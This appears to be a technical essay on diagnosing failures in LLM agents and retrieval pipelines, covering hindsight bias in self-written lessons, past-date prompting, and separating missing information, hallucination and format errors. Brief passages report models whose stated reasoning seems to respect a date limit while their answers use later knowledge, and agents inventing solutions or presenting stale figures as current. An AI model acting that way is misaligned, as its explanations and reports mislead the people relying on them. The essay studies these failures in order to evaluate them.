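Nakayashiki's study of agents that learn from their own runs is the closest experiment to a test of a no-hindsight instruction in failure analysis. Each agent writes a lesson after a task and reads it before the next. If a good decision fails by chance, the agent may write a lesson against it, just as an evaluator may criticize a component that did nothing wrong.

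Nakayashiki built 256 artificial "worlds," each with a routine task, two interchangeable tools and a log of how often each tool had worked. In one task, exporting sales records, one tool had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the other in 145. The previous run had used the better tool and failed with a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run in a single call. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the result of the previous run and the lesson, and chose which tool to try first.

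The basic prompt for writing lessons came from ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents, and has separate instructions for successes and failures. The instructions for failures are to "reflect and think why the trajectory failed" and to suggest strategies for preventing the failure. This wording implies that something needs to change, which is wrong when the only cause was bad luck.

Nakayashiki compared this prompt with two alternatives. The first added a three-sentence note asking the writer to judge whether the decision was "sound given only what was known before the outcome." The note explained that one outcome does not by itself show whether a decision was right, and told the writer to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The second used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and told the writer to say so if nothing needed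 to change.

Across 11 models, sessions given a lesson from the basic prompt chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time. The note reduced this to 7.5 percent and the neutral instruction to 3.1 percent. When the lesson was replaced with irrelevant information, the rate was 0.4 percent. Relative to that baseline, the note removed a little over a third of the harm and the neutral instruction about three quarters.

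The averages conceal large differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after reading a lesson from the basic prompt, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna rarely did. The table shows the other six.

| Model | Basic prompt | With the three-sentence note | Neutral instruction | Irrelevant information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
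| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

The note solved the problem for Gemini 3.8 Flash and nearly solved it for Grok 4.7, but made no clear difference for Qwen 3.8 Max, Mistral Large 4 or Kimi K3. A developer therefore cannot infer from one model's results that the note will work with another. The neutral instruction helped every model except Mistral Large 4, but it both dropped the failure-specific wording and allowed the writer to recommend no change, so Nakayashiki cannot say which of the two helped.

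Choosing the worse tool was not always clearly a mistake. In half of the worlds, failures were independent according to the log, so the last failure gave no reason to switch. The lesson raised the rate of choosing the worse tool by about 4 percentage points in those worlds. In the other half, the log did not include this information, so a cautious agent might reasonably have suspected that the better tool had broken. The lesson raised the rate by about 18 points there. In both cases, the lesson added no evidence to the log and the previous result.

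Lucky successes did much less harm. When the previous run had succeeded with the worse tool, the lesson had almost no effect on the next choice. This difference matters for failure analysis, which looks mainly at failed runs.

Some of the harm may arise when the agent reads the lesson rather than when it writes it. Among the sample lessons Nakayashiki prints, those that led to a worse choice advised switching tools after an error within a run. That advice is sensible, but in the next session the agent applied it to its first choice, before any error had occurred. A note about judging past decisions fairly would not necessarily prevent this. A prompt optimizer could make a similar mistake by turning advice about one kind of input into a rule for all inputs.

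The study also does not show whether the remedies have drawbacks. Every failure in it was temporary, so the right lesson was always to change nothing. An instruction that makes "no change" an easy answer could do well in this study and still suppress useful lessons when a tool is really broken.

### Models told to answer as of a past date

Researchers have also tested whether models can ignore facts they remember from training, by asking them to answer as of an earlier date. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared prompts that only told the model to suppose it was at an earlier date with prompts that also forbade using later information. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained a fact from after that date. In the two tasks with a single right answer, they counted only facts the model could recall without the date restriction.

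The table shows the percentage of leaks without the explicit prohibition and then with it.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a share price a year ahead | 86.6 → 7.2 | 86.6 → 43.9 | 36.2 → 5.9 |
| Give the date of an event one week ahead | 67.3 → 38.0 | 60.3 → 26.7 | 97.4 → 97.7 |
| List facts about a topic | 12.5 → 10.2 | 19.8 → 20.8 | 13.8 → 14.0 |
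| List notable research papers | 82.0 → 86.1 | 66.2 → 80.5 | 78.4 → 77.3 |

The prohibition helped a great deal with share prices but hardly at all with lists. GPT-4o stopped repeating the true share price, but it did not reason like someone who did not know it. The average gap between its predictions and those of human analysts grew from about 72 to 491.

Asking a model to check its answer afterward often worked better than telling it beforehand not to use what it knew. When Liu and colleagues asked Gemini to verify its answers and replace any that leaked, the leak rate for events one week ahead fell from 97.4 to 20.0 percent. The same step did not reduce leaks in the lists of facts.

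These models are old, but later ones have the same problem. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports overall leak rates on questions about events of 22.3 percent for GPT-5.4, 20.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 42.0 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Telling the model to "Use only information available before" a date worked better than telling it to "Assume today is" that date, and both instructions worked better before the question than after it. This suggests that an evaluator's prompt should state the restriction explicitly and place it before the trace, although Ding and colleagues did not test traces.

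A model's explanation does not reliably show whether it has followed an instruction to ignore what it knows. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared forecasts from models told to suppress their knowledge of past events with forecasts made in real ignorance, and found a 52 percent gap in performance. The models' written reasoning appeared to stay within the date limit even when their forecasts reflected later knowledge. Models trained for reasoning were worse at simulating ignorance, despite forecasting better overall. An evaluator could likewise write that it has disregarded the reference answer and still give a verdict that depends on it.

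Training has worked better than prompting. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write critiques of answers, explaining which facts became available too late, and trained smaller models to write such critiques. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B's leak rate on questions about events fell from 76.75 to 0.75 percent. Ordinary training on correct answers reduced it to 35.5 percent. In descriptions of topics, critique training reduced the leak rate from 21.8 to 14.0 percent and raised accuracy from 61.7 to 66.2 percent.

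The result for events is less impressive than it looks, because the leak rate does not penalize a model that avoids leaks by declining to answer. Declining to answer is less likely to explain the result for descriptions, because accuracy improved too. When Ding and colleagues replaced the critiques about dates with general critiques of accuracy, the benefit for descriptions disappeared. The model apparently had to learn to check each fact against the date, not just to be more accurate.

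### Checking the input instead of imagining ignorance

An evaluator with a trace has an advantage over the subjects of most of these experiments, because it can see the component's exact input. A juror cannot look up what a city official should have thought about the risk of a flood, and GPT-4.1 had no record of what it would have decided without knowing an applicant's race. The evaluator can often check where a fact appears in the input instead of asking what it would have concluded without knowing the answer.

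The evaluator can answer the second question without forgetting anything. An instruction could require it to quote the passage that gave the component the missing fact before blaming the component. In the museum example, no passage on the visitor page gives 1974, so the evaluator would have nothing to quote. A simple program could also check that the quotation appears in the component's input, which would catch an evaluator that copied the fact from the reference answer.

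This resembles the remedies that worked best elsewhere. People improved when they had to give reasons, and models often leaked less when they had to check a finished answer. Li and colleagues' trained evaluator also compares its initial judgment with the retrieved evidence before giving a verdict.

Quotation is less reliable when the input might imply a fact without stating it. The evaluator could quote the founder's retirement in 1973 and argue that the writer should have worked out the rest. The program would accept the quotation because it is genuine. The evaluator would need to answer a further question, such as whether the same passage fits 1968 or 1976 equally well. Quotation also cannot show what a component should have known from its training.

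A controlled experiment could test whether telling an evaluator to ignore what it knows works. A researcher could write pairs of pages about museums, invented so that the evaluator could not have learned their opening years in training. The pages in each pair would be identical except that only one would include the opening year. In every trace, the answer writer would output that the page does not give the year. That output is correct for one page and a local fault for the other, so an evaluator that never blames any component would be wrong on half of the traces.

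Evaluators would judge each trace with one of four prompts: no instruction, a general request to be careful, a no-hindsight line, or the requirement to quote. The request to be careful, like Fischhoff's "work hard" group, is meant to separate the effect of the warning's content from the effect of added urging. Running each prompt with and without the reference answer would show whether an instruction reduces the effect of knowing the answer or only makes the evaluator more lenient.

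Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the evaluators with the reference answer produced these results:

| Prompt | Writer blamed when the page lacked the year | Writer blamed when the page gave the year |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 30% | 90% |
| Instruction A | 12% | 89% |
| Instruction B | 12% | 72% |

Instructions A and B prevent the same amount of unfair blame. But B also makes the evaluator miss many real mistakes, so only A helps the evaluator tell real mistakes from actions that don't deserve blame.

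The experiment would need a few hundred pairs. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in unfair blame from 30 to 20 percent requires about 290 traces per prompt if each prompt has its own traces, and probably fewer if all four prompts share the same ones. Half of the pages should include a tempting clue like the founder's retirement, because hindsight is most likely to mislead evaluators when such a clue is present, and an instruction might work only without one.

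## Telling missing information, hallucination and format errors apart

Before deciding what went wrong in a real failure, an evaluator has to check the trace to see whether the component was given the relevant fact, whereas a researcher who invents pairs of museum pages already knows which ones give the opening year. TextResNet's prompt lists format error, hallucination and missing information without defining them, and its wording suggests that every failure belongs to exactly one of these categories.

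### Three properties that can occur together

Information is missing when the task needs a fact that the component's input neither states nor implies. This depends only on the input, so it is true before the component produces anything. A hallucination is a claim in the output that the input does not support and that the component had no other justification for making, so it depends on both the input and the output. A format error occurs when the output's content is right but its form prevents the next component or the scorer from accepting it.

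A single failure can combine missing information, hallucination and a format error. Suppose the visitor page lacks the opening year and the answer writer guesses, "The museum opened in nineteen seventy-four." The year is correct, but the writer had no grounds for it, so it is still a hallucination. The scorer then rejects the sentence because the year isn't in digits.

A developer fixes missing information by changing the retriever or the collection, hallucination by changing the answer writer's prompt, and a format error by changing the format instructions or the program that reads the output. If an evaluator must choose one label for a run with two problems, the other problem goes unrepaired.

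Missing information and hallucination often occur together, because incomplete evidence seems to make models more likely to invent answers. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient Context*, found that Google's open model Gemma answered 10.2 percent of questions wrongly when it had no documents and 66.1 percent wrongly when its documents did not contain enough information to answer the question.

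### The procedure

An evaluator can keep the three apart by working through three steps in order:

1. Normalize the output, which means converting it to a standard form, and score it again.
2. Using only the component's instructions and input, decide whether the input stated or implied the needed fact.
3. Check each claim in the output against the input.

Normalizing comes first because it takes little work and an evaluator that mistakes a right answer for a wrong one will look for a cause that does not exist. The evaluator then judges the input before reading the output, since a confident "1968" might make a vague passage seem to support that year. A program can do the scoring, so whoever judges the input never needs to see the reference answer.

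The evaluator completes all three steps even if the first one turns up a problem. The table applies them to six versions of the museum example.

| Version | Output | Right after normalizing? | Year in the input? | Claims supported? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year absent and invented | "The museum opened in 1968." | no | no | no | Missing information and hallucination |
| Year absent, gap reported | "The page does not say when the museum opened." | no | no | yes | Missing information |
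| Year present and ignored | "The page does not say when the museum opened." | no | yes | no | Overlooked fact |
| Year present, another invented | "The museum opened in 1968." | no | yes | no | Hallucination |
| Year present, right answer in a rejected format | "The museum opened in nineteen seventy-four." | yes | yes | yes | Format error |
| Year absent, lucky guess in a rejected format | "The museum opened in nineteen seventy-four." | yes | no | no | All three |

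The overlooked fact and the hallucination with the year present get the same three answers. In both cases the output contradicts the page, so both are hallucinations under a strict reading of the definition. A separate name for the overlooked fact is still useful because the two errors need different fixes. If the writer overlooked the year, the fix is more careful reading, and a rule against making things up would not help.

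A format error is a component's fault only if the component was told which format to use. If the answer writer's instructions asked for digits, spelling out the year was the writer's fault. If they asked only for one sentence, a competent writer could have produced the same output, and the developer should change the instructions or the scorer. Blaming a component for breaking a format rule it never received is the same mistake as blaming it for not knowing a year it was never given.

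The three properties do not cover every failure. If the visitor page wrongly gives the year as 1975 and the writer repeats it, the input was sufficient, the claim is supported and the format is correct. The fault is still upstream, but the information was false rather than missing.

### Normalizing the output

Scores can depend heavily on how strictly the scorer treats formatting. In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 485 questions that require several tool calls, such as a web search followed by a calculation. They scored the answers in two ways. A program compared each answer with the reference answer, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces in text, ignoring the order of items where it did not matter, and allowing a tolerance for numbers. Separately, GPT-4 Turbo labeled each answer "Incorrect," "Correct" or "Correct with Bad Formatting," and the last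 two counted as right.

| Model | Right according to GPT-4 Turbo | Right according to the program |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 58.7% | 43.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.0% | 42.9% |
| Command R+ | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8% | 11.8% |

Nath and colleagues inspected the answers that only GPT-4 Turbo had accepted and traced every disagreement to formatting. The stricter scoring moved o1-preview from first place to sixth and marked all of Command R+'s roughly 127 correct answers wrong. An evaluator that received those runs as failures and did not normalize the answers would have had to find a fault in each one.

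Scoring can also be too lenient. In *FAIR-RAG*, Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025) compared question-answering pipelines on several scores, including whether the output contained the reference answer and whether a small language model, Llama 3 8B, judged it equivalent. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, only 1.8 percent of outputs from a method called ReAct contained the reference answer, but the judge accepted 37.6 percent. An ordinary retrieval pipeline included the reference answer in 13.7 percent of its outputs, and the judge accepted almost the same share as for ReAct, 38.0 percent.

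Some answers are right without containing the exact reference text, for example when they write a date differently, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The judge may have been accepting answers it should have rejected. A human expert who did not know the judge's decisions agreed with 90 percent of them in a sample of 300. However, the sample pooled all the datasets, so the judge could still have been much too lenient on one dataset or with one method.

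It is safer to let a program make predictable conversions, such as turning number words into digits or extracting a field from a structured output, and to use a language model only for answers that still do not match. The numeric tolerance should depend on the kind of answer. A margin of 1 percent is reasonable for a country's area, but for the year 1974 it would accept anything from 1955 to 1993. The program should also reject "1973 or 1974," even though it contains the right year.

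Some errors are partly about format and partly about content. Aghajani Asl and colleagues mention an answer of "1922" to a question that asked for a decade, where the reference answer was "1920s." A program could convert the year to its decade, which would be fair for most purposes. It could not convert "1920s" to a year, because the decade does not identify one. A sensible rule is that normalizing may rewrite or discard information in the output but never add any.

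### Judging the input

Joren and colleagues developed a test that closely matches the second step. They define a question's context, meaning the documents supplied with it, as sufficient if the information in those documents allows a plausible answer. Their rater is a language model that receives only the question and the documents, so neither the reference answer nor the output under review can influence its verdict.

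The best version of the rater, Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example in its prompt, matched human labels in 93 percent of 115 cases. At that rate, an evaluator using it on 200 failures would misjudge the input in about 14. It would blame some components that lacked the fact and excuse others that had it.

Joren and colleagues then used the rater to sort the answers of several models. Large models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did well when the documents were sufficient, but otherwise they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Smaller models often invented an answer or declined to give one even with sufficient documents. Models also answered some questions correctly from insufficient documents. Evaluators therefore can't tell from an answer's correctness alone whether the input was complete.

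The rater needs two adjustments before it can judge a component in a pipeline. First, the question should be the component's own task, because the facts a component needs depend on what it has to produce. The museum's retriever can search for the year without being given it. Second, the documents should be exactly those the component received. Aghajani Asl and colleagues' pipeline filters out irrelevant documents before they reach the answer writer, and the filter sometimes removes useful ones. An evaluator that checked the unfiltered documents could conclude that the writer had a fact it never received.

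The rater's accuracy may not carry over to other models and questions. Aghajani Asl and colleagues use Llama 3 8B for a similar check, which decides whether their pipeline keeps searching. Another language model graded those decisions and found 83.2 percent correct on MuSiQue, 81.7 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 72.0 percent on HotpotQA, but only 54.4 percent on TriviaQA, whose questions mostly ask for a single fact. Aghajani Asl and colleagues explain that sufficiency can be more ambiguous for such questions. The museum question also asks for a single fact, so it may not be an easy case.

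A sufficiency rater also doesn't check whether the documents are true. This is appropriate when judging a component, which usually can't check either. But a "sufficient" rating doesn't show that the retriever did its job, because the documents it returned may be false.

### Checking each claim

In the third step, the evaluator splits the output into claims and checks each for support. Suppose the answer writer outputs, "The museum, founded by a watchmaker who retired in 1973, opened in 1974." The visitor page supports two of the three claims, the founder's occupation and the retirement date. It neither supports nor contradicts the opening year, so that claim is a hallucination even though it is true. An evaluator that judged the sentence as a whole might find the opening year more credible because the other two claims are supported.

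For each claim, the evaluator should record whether the input supports it, contradicts it or does not address it. A contradicted claim suggests the component misread its input, and an unaddressed claim suggests it added something. This is easier to check if the component has to cite its sources. Aghajani Asl and colleagues tell their answer writer to attach a reference to every claim, so a checker can go directly to the cited document.

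An answer can be wrong even when its words and numbers match the source, so checking for matches is not enough. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested commercial AI agents on 94 tasks from seven companies, and some of the errors they describe would pass such a check. In one research report, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified a paper but gave its accuracy as 43.3 percent, which was the result on one benchmark. The task asked for the average, which was 62.1 percent. A checker that searched the paper for "43.3" would find it. In another report, GLM-5 used nearly all the right words but reversed a paper's main finding about which of two training methods preserves a model's old abilities.

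The checker therefore has to compare whole statements, including what each number measures and which way a relationship runs. It also needs the component's instructions, because they can support claims that the documents don't. "The page does not say when the museum opened" is a claim about the whole page, so the checker has to read all of it rather than look for a supporting sentence.

### Formal rules for reported gaps

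Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, wrote formal rules for ten types of agent failure. Their system, AgentScope, converts a trace into a graph of steps and then checks the steps against each rule separately. Two of the rules concern missing facts:

insufficient context: ∃ n ∈ N_claim such that infoAbsent(n, W₁, …, Wₘ)

context miss: ∃ n ∈ N_claim such that infoPresent(n, W₁, …, Wₘ) or confidentUngrounded(n, W₁, …, Wₘ)

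The symbol ∃ means "there exists." N_claim is the set of steps at which the agent states that it lacks information, which AgentScope finds partly by looking for phrases such as "cannot be determined." W₁ to Wₘ are stretches of the trace before such a step. For each function, a language model answers a yes-or-no question. For infoAbsent, the question is whether the supposedly missing information is absent from those stretches, and for infoPresent, whether it appears in at least one of them. For confidentUngrounded, the question is whether the agent reached a definite conclusion without citing evidence.

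These rules separate two museum versions with identical outputs. In both, the writer reports that the page lacks the year. The failure is insufficient context if the page does lack it, and a context miss if the page includes it.

But the rule for insufficient context applies only when the agent says that something is missing. If the writer invents 1968 instead, the rule does not apply, even though the page lacks the year. AgentScope could still detect the invention under its "wrong context" rule, which covers information the agent made up, but it would not record that the year was missing from the input.

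This could mislead a developer who uses the counts to judge the retriever. Suppose the same retriever is used in two pipelines and returns 100 pages without the date in each. The answer writer in the first pipeline reports the gap 90 times, while the one in the second reports it 20 times and invents a year 80 times. The developer would see 90 cases of insufficient context in the first pipeline and 20 in the second, although the retriever was equally bad in both. Judging the input separately from the output avoids this problem.

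The rule for context miss has a smaller flaw. Bi and colleagues' description includes any failure to use available information when it was needed, but their formula covers only steps where the agent claims that information is missing. The formula would therefore exclude a writer that ignored the year on the page and answered "1968", even though that error fits the description.

W should contain only what the component received. For a single agent that keeps its whole history, that is probably everything earlier in the trace. In a pipeline, it may be only selected fields. If W includes more, the evaluator could find the year in another component's input and blame the answer writer for overlooking it.

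Bi and colleagues tested whether AgentScope could name the type of failure in 303 traces. They made each trace by deliberately introducing one of the ten types into a successful run. Using GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, AgentScope named the right type 42 to 46 percent of the time. The same models named it 18 to 21 percent of the time when given the full trace and descriptions of the types in a single prompt. Supplying the solution to the original task changed each of these figures by less than two percentage points.

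The improvement is some evidence for asking about each type of failure separately. It is not conclusive, because AgentScope also reorganizes the trace, and a method gets credit if any of the types it names is correct. Even in the better result, the method was wrong more than half the time. Asking separate questions also takes more model calls and time. A four-step trace took 7 calls and about 25 seconds, and a 120-step trace took 242 calls and about 750 seconds.

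### Published error categories

Other researchers have sorted failures into their own categories, and the names do not match up well. The table shows where each of the three properties would fall.

| Source | The input lacked a fact | The output had an unsupported claim | The output had the wrong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghajani Asl and colleagues | Retrieval failure | Part of generation failure | No category of its own |
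| Nath and colleagues | No category of its own | Hallucinated information | Incorrect tool call formatting |
| Lu and colleagues | Part of information retrieval failure | Part of information retrieval failure | Format compliance failure |
| Bi and colleagues | Insufficient context, if the agent reports it | Part of wrong context | Part of instruction unfollowing, or invocation issue for tool calls |

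The most confusing category name is Nath and colleagues' "Final Answer Missing Information." It means that the answer left out part of what the user asked for, even though the agent had worked it out. A developer who thought it meant that the agent lacked input would repair the wrong component. Nath and colleagues allow several categories for one failure, which suits runs with more than one problem.

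Aghajani Asl and colleagues assigned each of 200 failures to the one part of the pipeline responsible for it. Retrieval failures made up 32.5 percent, and generation failures, in which the writer had the right evidence but still answered wrongly, made up 31.0 percent. Mistakes in checking whether the evidence was sufficient accounted for 24.5 percent, and mistakes in writing search queries or filtering documents accounted for 12.0 percent.

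Information was missing in more than 32.5 percent of these failures, because some errors in the evidence check stopped the search too early and also left the answer writer without a fact it needed. The main cause of retrieval failures was that the collection did not contain the information, so most of them were not caused by the retriever. The museum's opening year may also have been missing from the collection.

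A scheme that gives each failed run one label needs a rule for choosing which failure to label. Zhang and colleagues label the earliest decisive error, while AgentScope chooses the failure that best explains the bad outcome. Bi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a web-browsing agent from Zhang and colleagues' collection. The human label marks step 4, where the agent opened a page of search results but did not extract the details it needed. Bi and colleagues consider that a reasonable intermediate step and put more weight on steps 11 and 15, where the agent kept clicking the same page and learned nothing.

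Recording only the earliest error or only the most damaging one loses information. If the museum's retriever returns a page without the year and the writer invents 1968, an evaluator that records only the earliest error will identify the retriever's omission but not the invented date. Recording only the most damaging error might identify the invention but not the missing year. An evaluator that records all three properties can postpone the choice until a developer decides what to repair first.

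It is not clear how reliably people apply any of these categories. In a study by Lu and colleagues, two experts agreed on 84.7 percent of 1,000 judgments about whether an output met a particular requirement. Their kappa was 0.69, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The automated judge's kappa with each expert was 0.70 and 0.78. Aghajani Asl and colleagues report that a human expert agreed with a language model on 95 percent of 100 ratings of intermediate outputs. These figures measure agreement about the quality of outputs, and two people who agree that an answer is bad may still disagree about why.

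There is less evidence on the categories themselves. Nath and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo assign their categories, inspected individual cases and found the results "reasonably accurate." Aghajani Asl and colleagues combined a language model's labels with an expert's review. A developer who plans to rely on such labels should have two people independently answer the three questions for perhaps fifty failures and calculate kappa for each question. Agreement will probably be high on format, which a program can mostly check, and lower on whether the input implied a fact.

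### When the evidence is partial

An input can contain only some of the needed facts, and a single verdict of "insufficient" doesn't show which ones are missing. Aghajani Asl and colleagues' evidence check addresses this by turning the question into a checklist. In their example, a user wants to compare the architecture of the building that houses the *Mona Lisa* with that of the London museum with the Rosetta Stone. The first search identifies the Louvre and the British Museum but finds nothing about their styles. The checklist then has two confirmed items and two gaps, which the next search can target.

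An evaluator can use the same method. Suppose the user asks who founded the clock museum and when it opened, and the page gives only the founder. The writer might name the founder and then report that the year is missing, silently omit the year, or invent one. The input lacks the year in all three cases, but only the last output contains a hallucination.

Vague evidence is partial too. If the page dates the museum's opening to the mid-1970s, it supports "the mid-1970s" but not "1974." The writer's claim should be no more precise than its evidence, and the evaluator should compare the two at that level of precision.

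Sometimes the fact a question asks for does not exist, so no search could find it. In another example from Aghajani Asl and colleagues, the question is in which city the lead scientist who broke the Enigma code was buried. Their system identifies Alan Turing and lists his burial place as missing information. Turing was cremated and his ashes were scattered, so the right answer is to correct the question. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that when purchasing problems had no solution because the requirements conflicted, most agents made up a "best effort" solution instead of reporting that none existed. An evaluator should record such cases separately from missing information, since a better retriever would not help.

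### When the fact is buried in a long input

If the opening year appears once in the middle of a 200-page catalog, the definition counts it as present, and an answer writer that fails to find it has overlooked it. But even a competent component may miss one line in a very long text, so the evaluator should record the fact as present and note where it was. If many overlooked facts come from long inputs, the best repair may be to have the retriever return shorter passages, even though the answer writer missed the facts.

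Evaluators can also miss information in long inputs. An evaluator that overlooks the year will report that it was missing and wrongly excuse the component. Its mistakes will tend to occur on the same inputs where the component failed, so the two errors hide each other. A second rating from the same model may not help much.

As a safeguard, a program can search the input for the reference answer and pass any matching passages to the rater, without indicating that they contain the answer. Neither a match nor the lack of one is conclusive. The digits 1974 might belong to a catalog number, and a page might imply the year without printing it, for example by saying that the museum opened a year after the founder retired in 1973. But a match in a passage about the museum's history would be a good reason for the rater to look again.

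Dividing the input into sections and rating each one separately also makes a buried fact easier to find, but it can miss facts that follow only from two passages read together. If one section gives the retirement date and another says that the museum opened a year later, neither section alone establishes when the museum opened. The rater would need to extract the relevant statements from every section and then judge them together.

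### When the component may know the fact from training

A language model should sometimes supply facts that are not in its input. Aghajani Asl and colleagues' full system sends very easy questions, such as the capital of France, to a language model without retrieving anything. A checker that compared the answer "Paris" only with the input would flag it as a hallucination. The model's training is a legitimate source here because the designers chose to rely on it.

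The evaluator can usually classify a failure by checking the component's instructions. The museum's answer writer has to use only the page, so a year from its training would be unsupported even if it were right. If the instructions allowed general knowledge, the writer could answer 1793 to a question about the Louvre, and the evaluator should not report that year as missing information. If the instructions don't specify whether general knowledge is allowed, the evaluator has to consider what the developer intended, and noting that the prompt is ambiguous may be more useful than judging the writer.

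Permission to use general knowledge does not cover facts that may have changed. Lu and colleagues describe a task about the latest funding round of the legal technology company Harvey, which had raised $160 million at a valuation of $8 billion. Claude Opus 4.6 did not find these figures and instead reported an earlier round of about $300 million at a valuation of about $3 billion, without warning that the information might be out of date. Failures of this kind made up about 30 percent of the information retrieval errors that Lu and colleagues analyzed.

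The Harvey report has both missing information and a hallucination. The agent's searches had not returned the figures it needed, and it presented old ones as current. If an evaluator recorded only the hallucination, a developer might add a warning against making things up, but the agent would still lack the figures. Whether the agent should have searched further or reported the gap is a separate question.

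An evaluator can get some idea of which facts a component's model learned in training by asking the same model the question several times without any documents. If it answers 1793 every time for the Louvre but a different year every time for the clock museum, it probably learned the first date and is guessing the second. A consistent answer can still be wrong or out of date. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 made the same mistake about Harvey in two different agent products.

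## When a component should have noticed the gap

An evaluator that finds a fact missing from a component's input still has to judge what the component did without it. Suppose the museum's answer writer receives the page without the opening year and outputs "1968." The writer could not have found the correct year, 1974, on that page, but it could have reported that the page gave no date. An instruction not to blame components for unseen facts can lead an evaluator to excuse the writer anyway, which is the opposite error from hindsight bias.

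### Reporting, asking and fetching

A component that lacks a fact may be able to fetch it with a tool, ask someone who knows it, or report that it is missing. *When2Call* (2025), a multiple-choice test of tool use, gives models the same three options plus a direct answer. Every question in the test requires a tool, such as a database, so a direct answer always counts as a hallucination.

A component's duties depend on its instructions and its powers.

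| Duty | When a component has it | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | It has a tool that could find the fact | An answer writer with a search tool never looks for the museum's history |
| Ask | Someone can answer, and the component cannot find the fact itself | The city has two clock museums, and the writer picks one without asking the user which |
| Report | Its output format leaves room to say so | The writer invents 1968 |

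The museum's answer writer has no search tool and nobody to ask, so its only duty is to report the gap. It can do this within its instructions, because "The page does not say when the museum opened" is one sentence based only on the page. If the instructions required a four-digit year and nothing else, the writer could not comply honestly, and the developer should change the instructions.

An agent that can do more is responsible for more. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to return a shirt and buy it in a larger size. The agent finds that the user ordered several shirts, so it should ask which one to return. It then finds that the larger size is out of stock, so it should report this and ask what the user wants instead. Only the user knows which shirt to return, but the agent can check the stock itself, and asking the user to do it would waste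 their time. A sensible order is to look up what the tools can find, ask for what only someone else knows, and report whatever is still missing.

### AgentOmnia's rule about the moment of decision

*AgentOmnia* (2026), a July report on training agents by a team at Huawei Cloud, includes a prompt for diagnosing failed runs. It tells the evaluator to judge whether the agent had a fact "at the moment of decision, not system-wide." The prompt calls it useless to check whether the fact existed somewhere in the system, because it almost always did. The evaluator instead checks what the agent had retrieved by the time it made the wrong decision, and chooses one of four labels:

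| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| had_and_used | The agent retrieved the fact and used it correctly |
| had_but_misused | The agent retrieved the fact but ignored or misread it |
| not_retrieved | The agent did not fetch the fact |
| uncertain | The trace does not settle the question |

In the evaluator's prompt, one example of "not_retrieved" is an agent that checked only one of five orders. The evaluator must also note how many orders the agent checked and how many existed, and look for the decision behind a visible mistake. For example, if the agent used the wrong order number, the root cause may be that it stopped searching after the first order.

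Like a no-hindsight instruction, this rule keeps the evaluator from assuming that the agent had a fact just because the fact existed. The agent is still at fault, though, because it could have opened the other four orders. The museum's answer writer could not have retrieved anything, so "not_retrieved" would not be a criticism of it. A developer who copies the rule into a pipeline should also tell the evaluator which tools each component has.

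AgentOmnia's evaluator sees the outcome and a reference run, so hindsight can still bias how it applies the label. Suppose a customer wants to return a blue lamp, and the agent finds one in the first order and stops. If the customer meant another blue lamp in the fourth order, an evaluator who knows this will readily call the search incomplete. But whether the agent was careless depends on what it had seen when it stopped, such as a list showing four more orders from the same month.

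One of AgentOmnia's sample diagnoses shows how hard this judgment can be. An agent searching for a workshop left several required filters as empty text, and the search returned nothing. The diagnosis attributed the failure to the agent misusing the tool. But one of the proposed repairs was to document that the tool treats empty text as an exact match, which suggests that the tool's description had not explained this. The first failed search was therefore understandable, but repeating it was harder to excuse because the agent could see that such searches returned nothing.

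### How well models recognize insufficient input

In *ClinDet-Bench*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell an incomplete input from an insufficient one. They wrote 188 patient cases based on 16 medical scoring systems. One of these, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

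When a case omits some items, the total could be anything from a minimum, S_min, to a maximum, S_max. If T is the threshold, the right answer is:

- "met" if S_min ≥ T
- "not met" if S_max < T
- "unable to determine" if S_min < T ≤ S_max

An 80-year-old with high blood pressure already has 2 points, so the risk is high even if the case doesn't mention diabetes. An 80-year-old with none of the other conditions has 1 point without diabetes and 2 with it, so the model should decline to decide if the case doesn't mention diabetes.

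Watanabe and colleagues tested each model only on scoring systems it had explained correctly. The table shows the percentage of right answers for five of the eight models. In the cautious prompt, the researchers asked the model to reason step by step and encouraged it to answer "unable to determine" when it was uncertain.

| Model | Complete | Incomplete but sufficient | Insufficient | Incomplete but sufficient, cautious prompt | Insufficient, cautious prompt |
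|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 90% | 9% | 83% | 30% |
| o3-pro | 100% | 97% | 39% | 97% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 98% | 53% | 98% | 60% |
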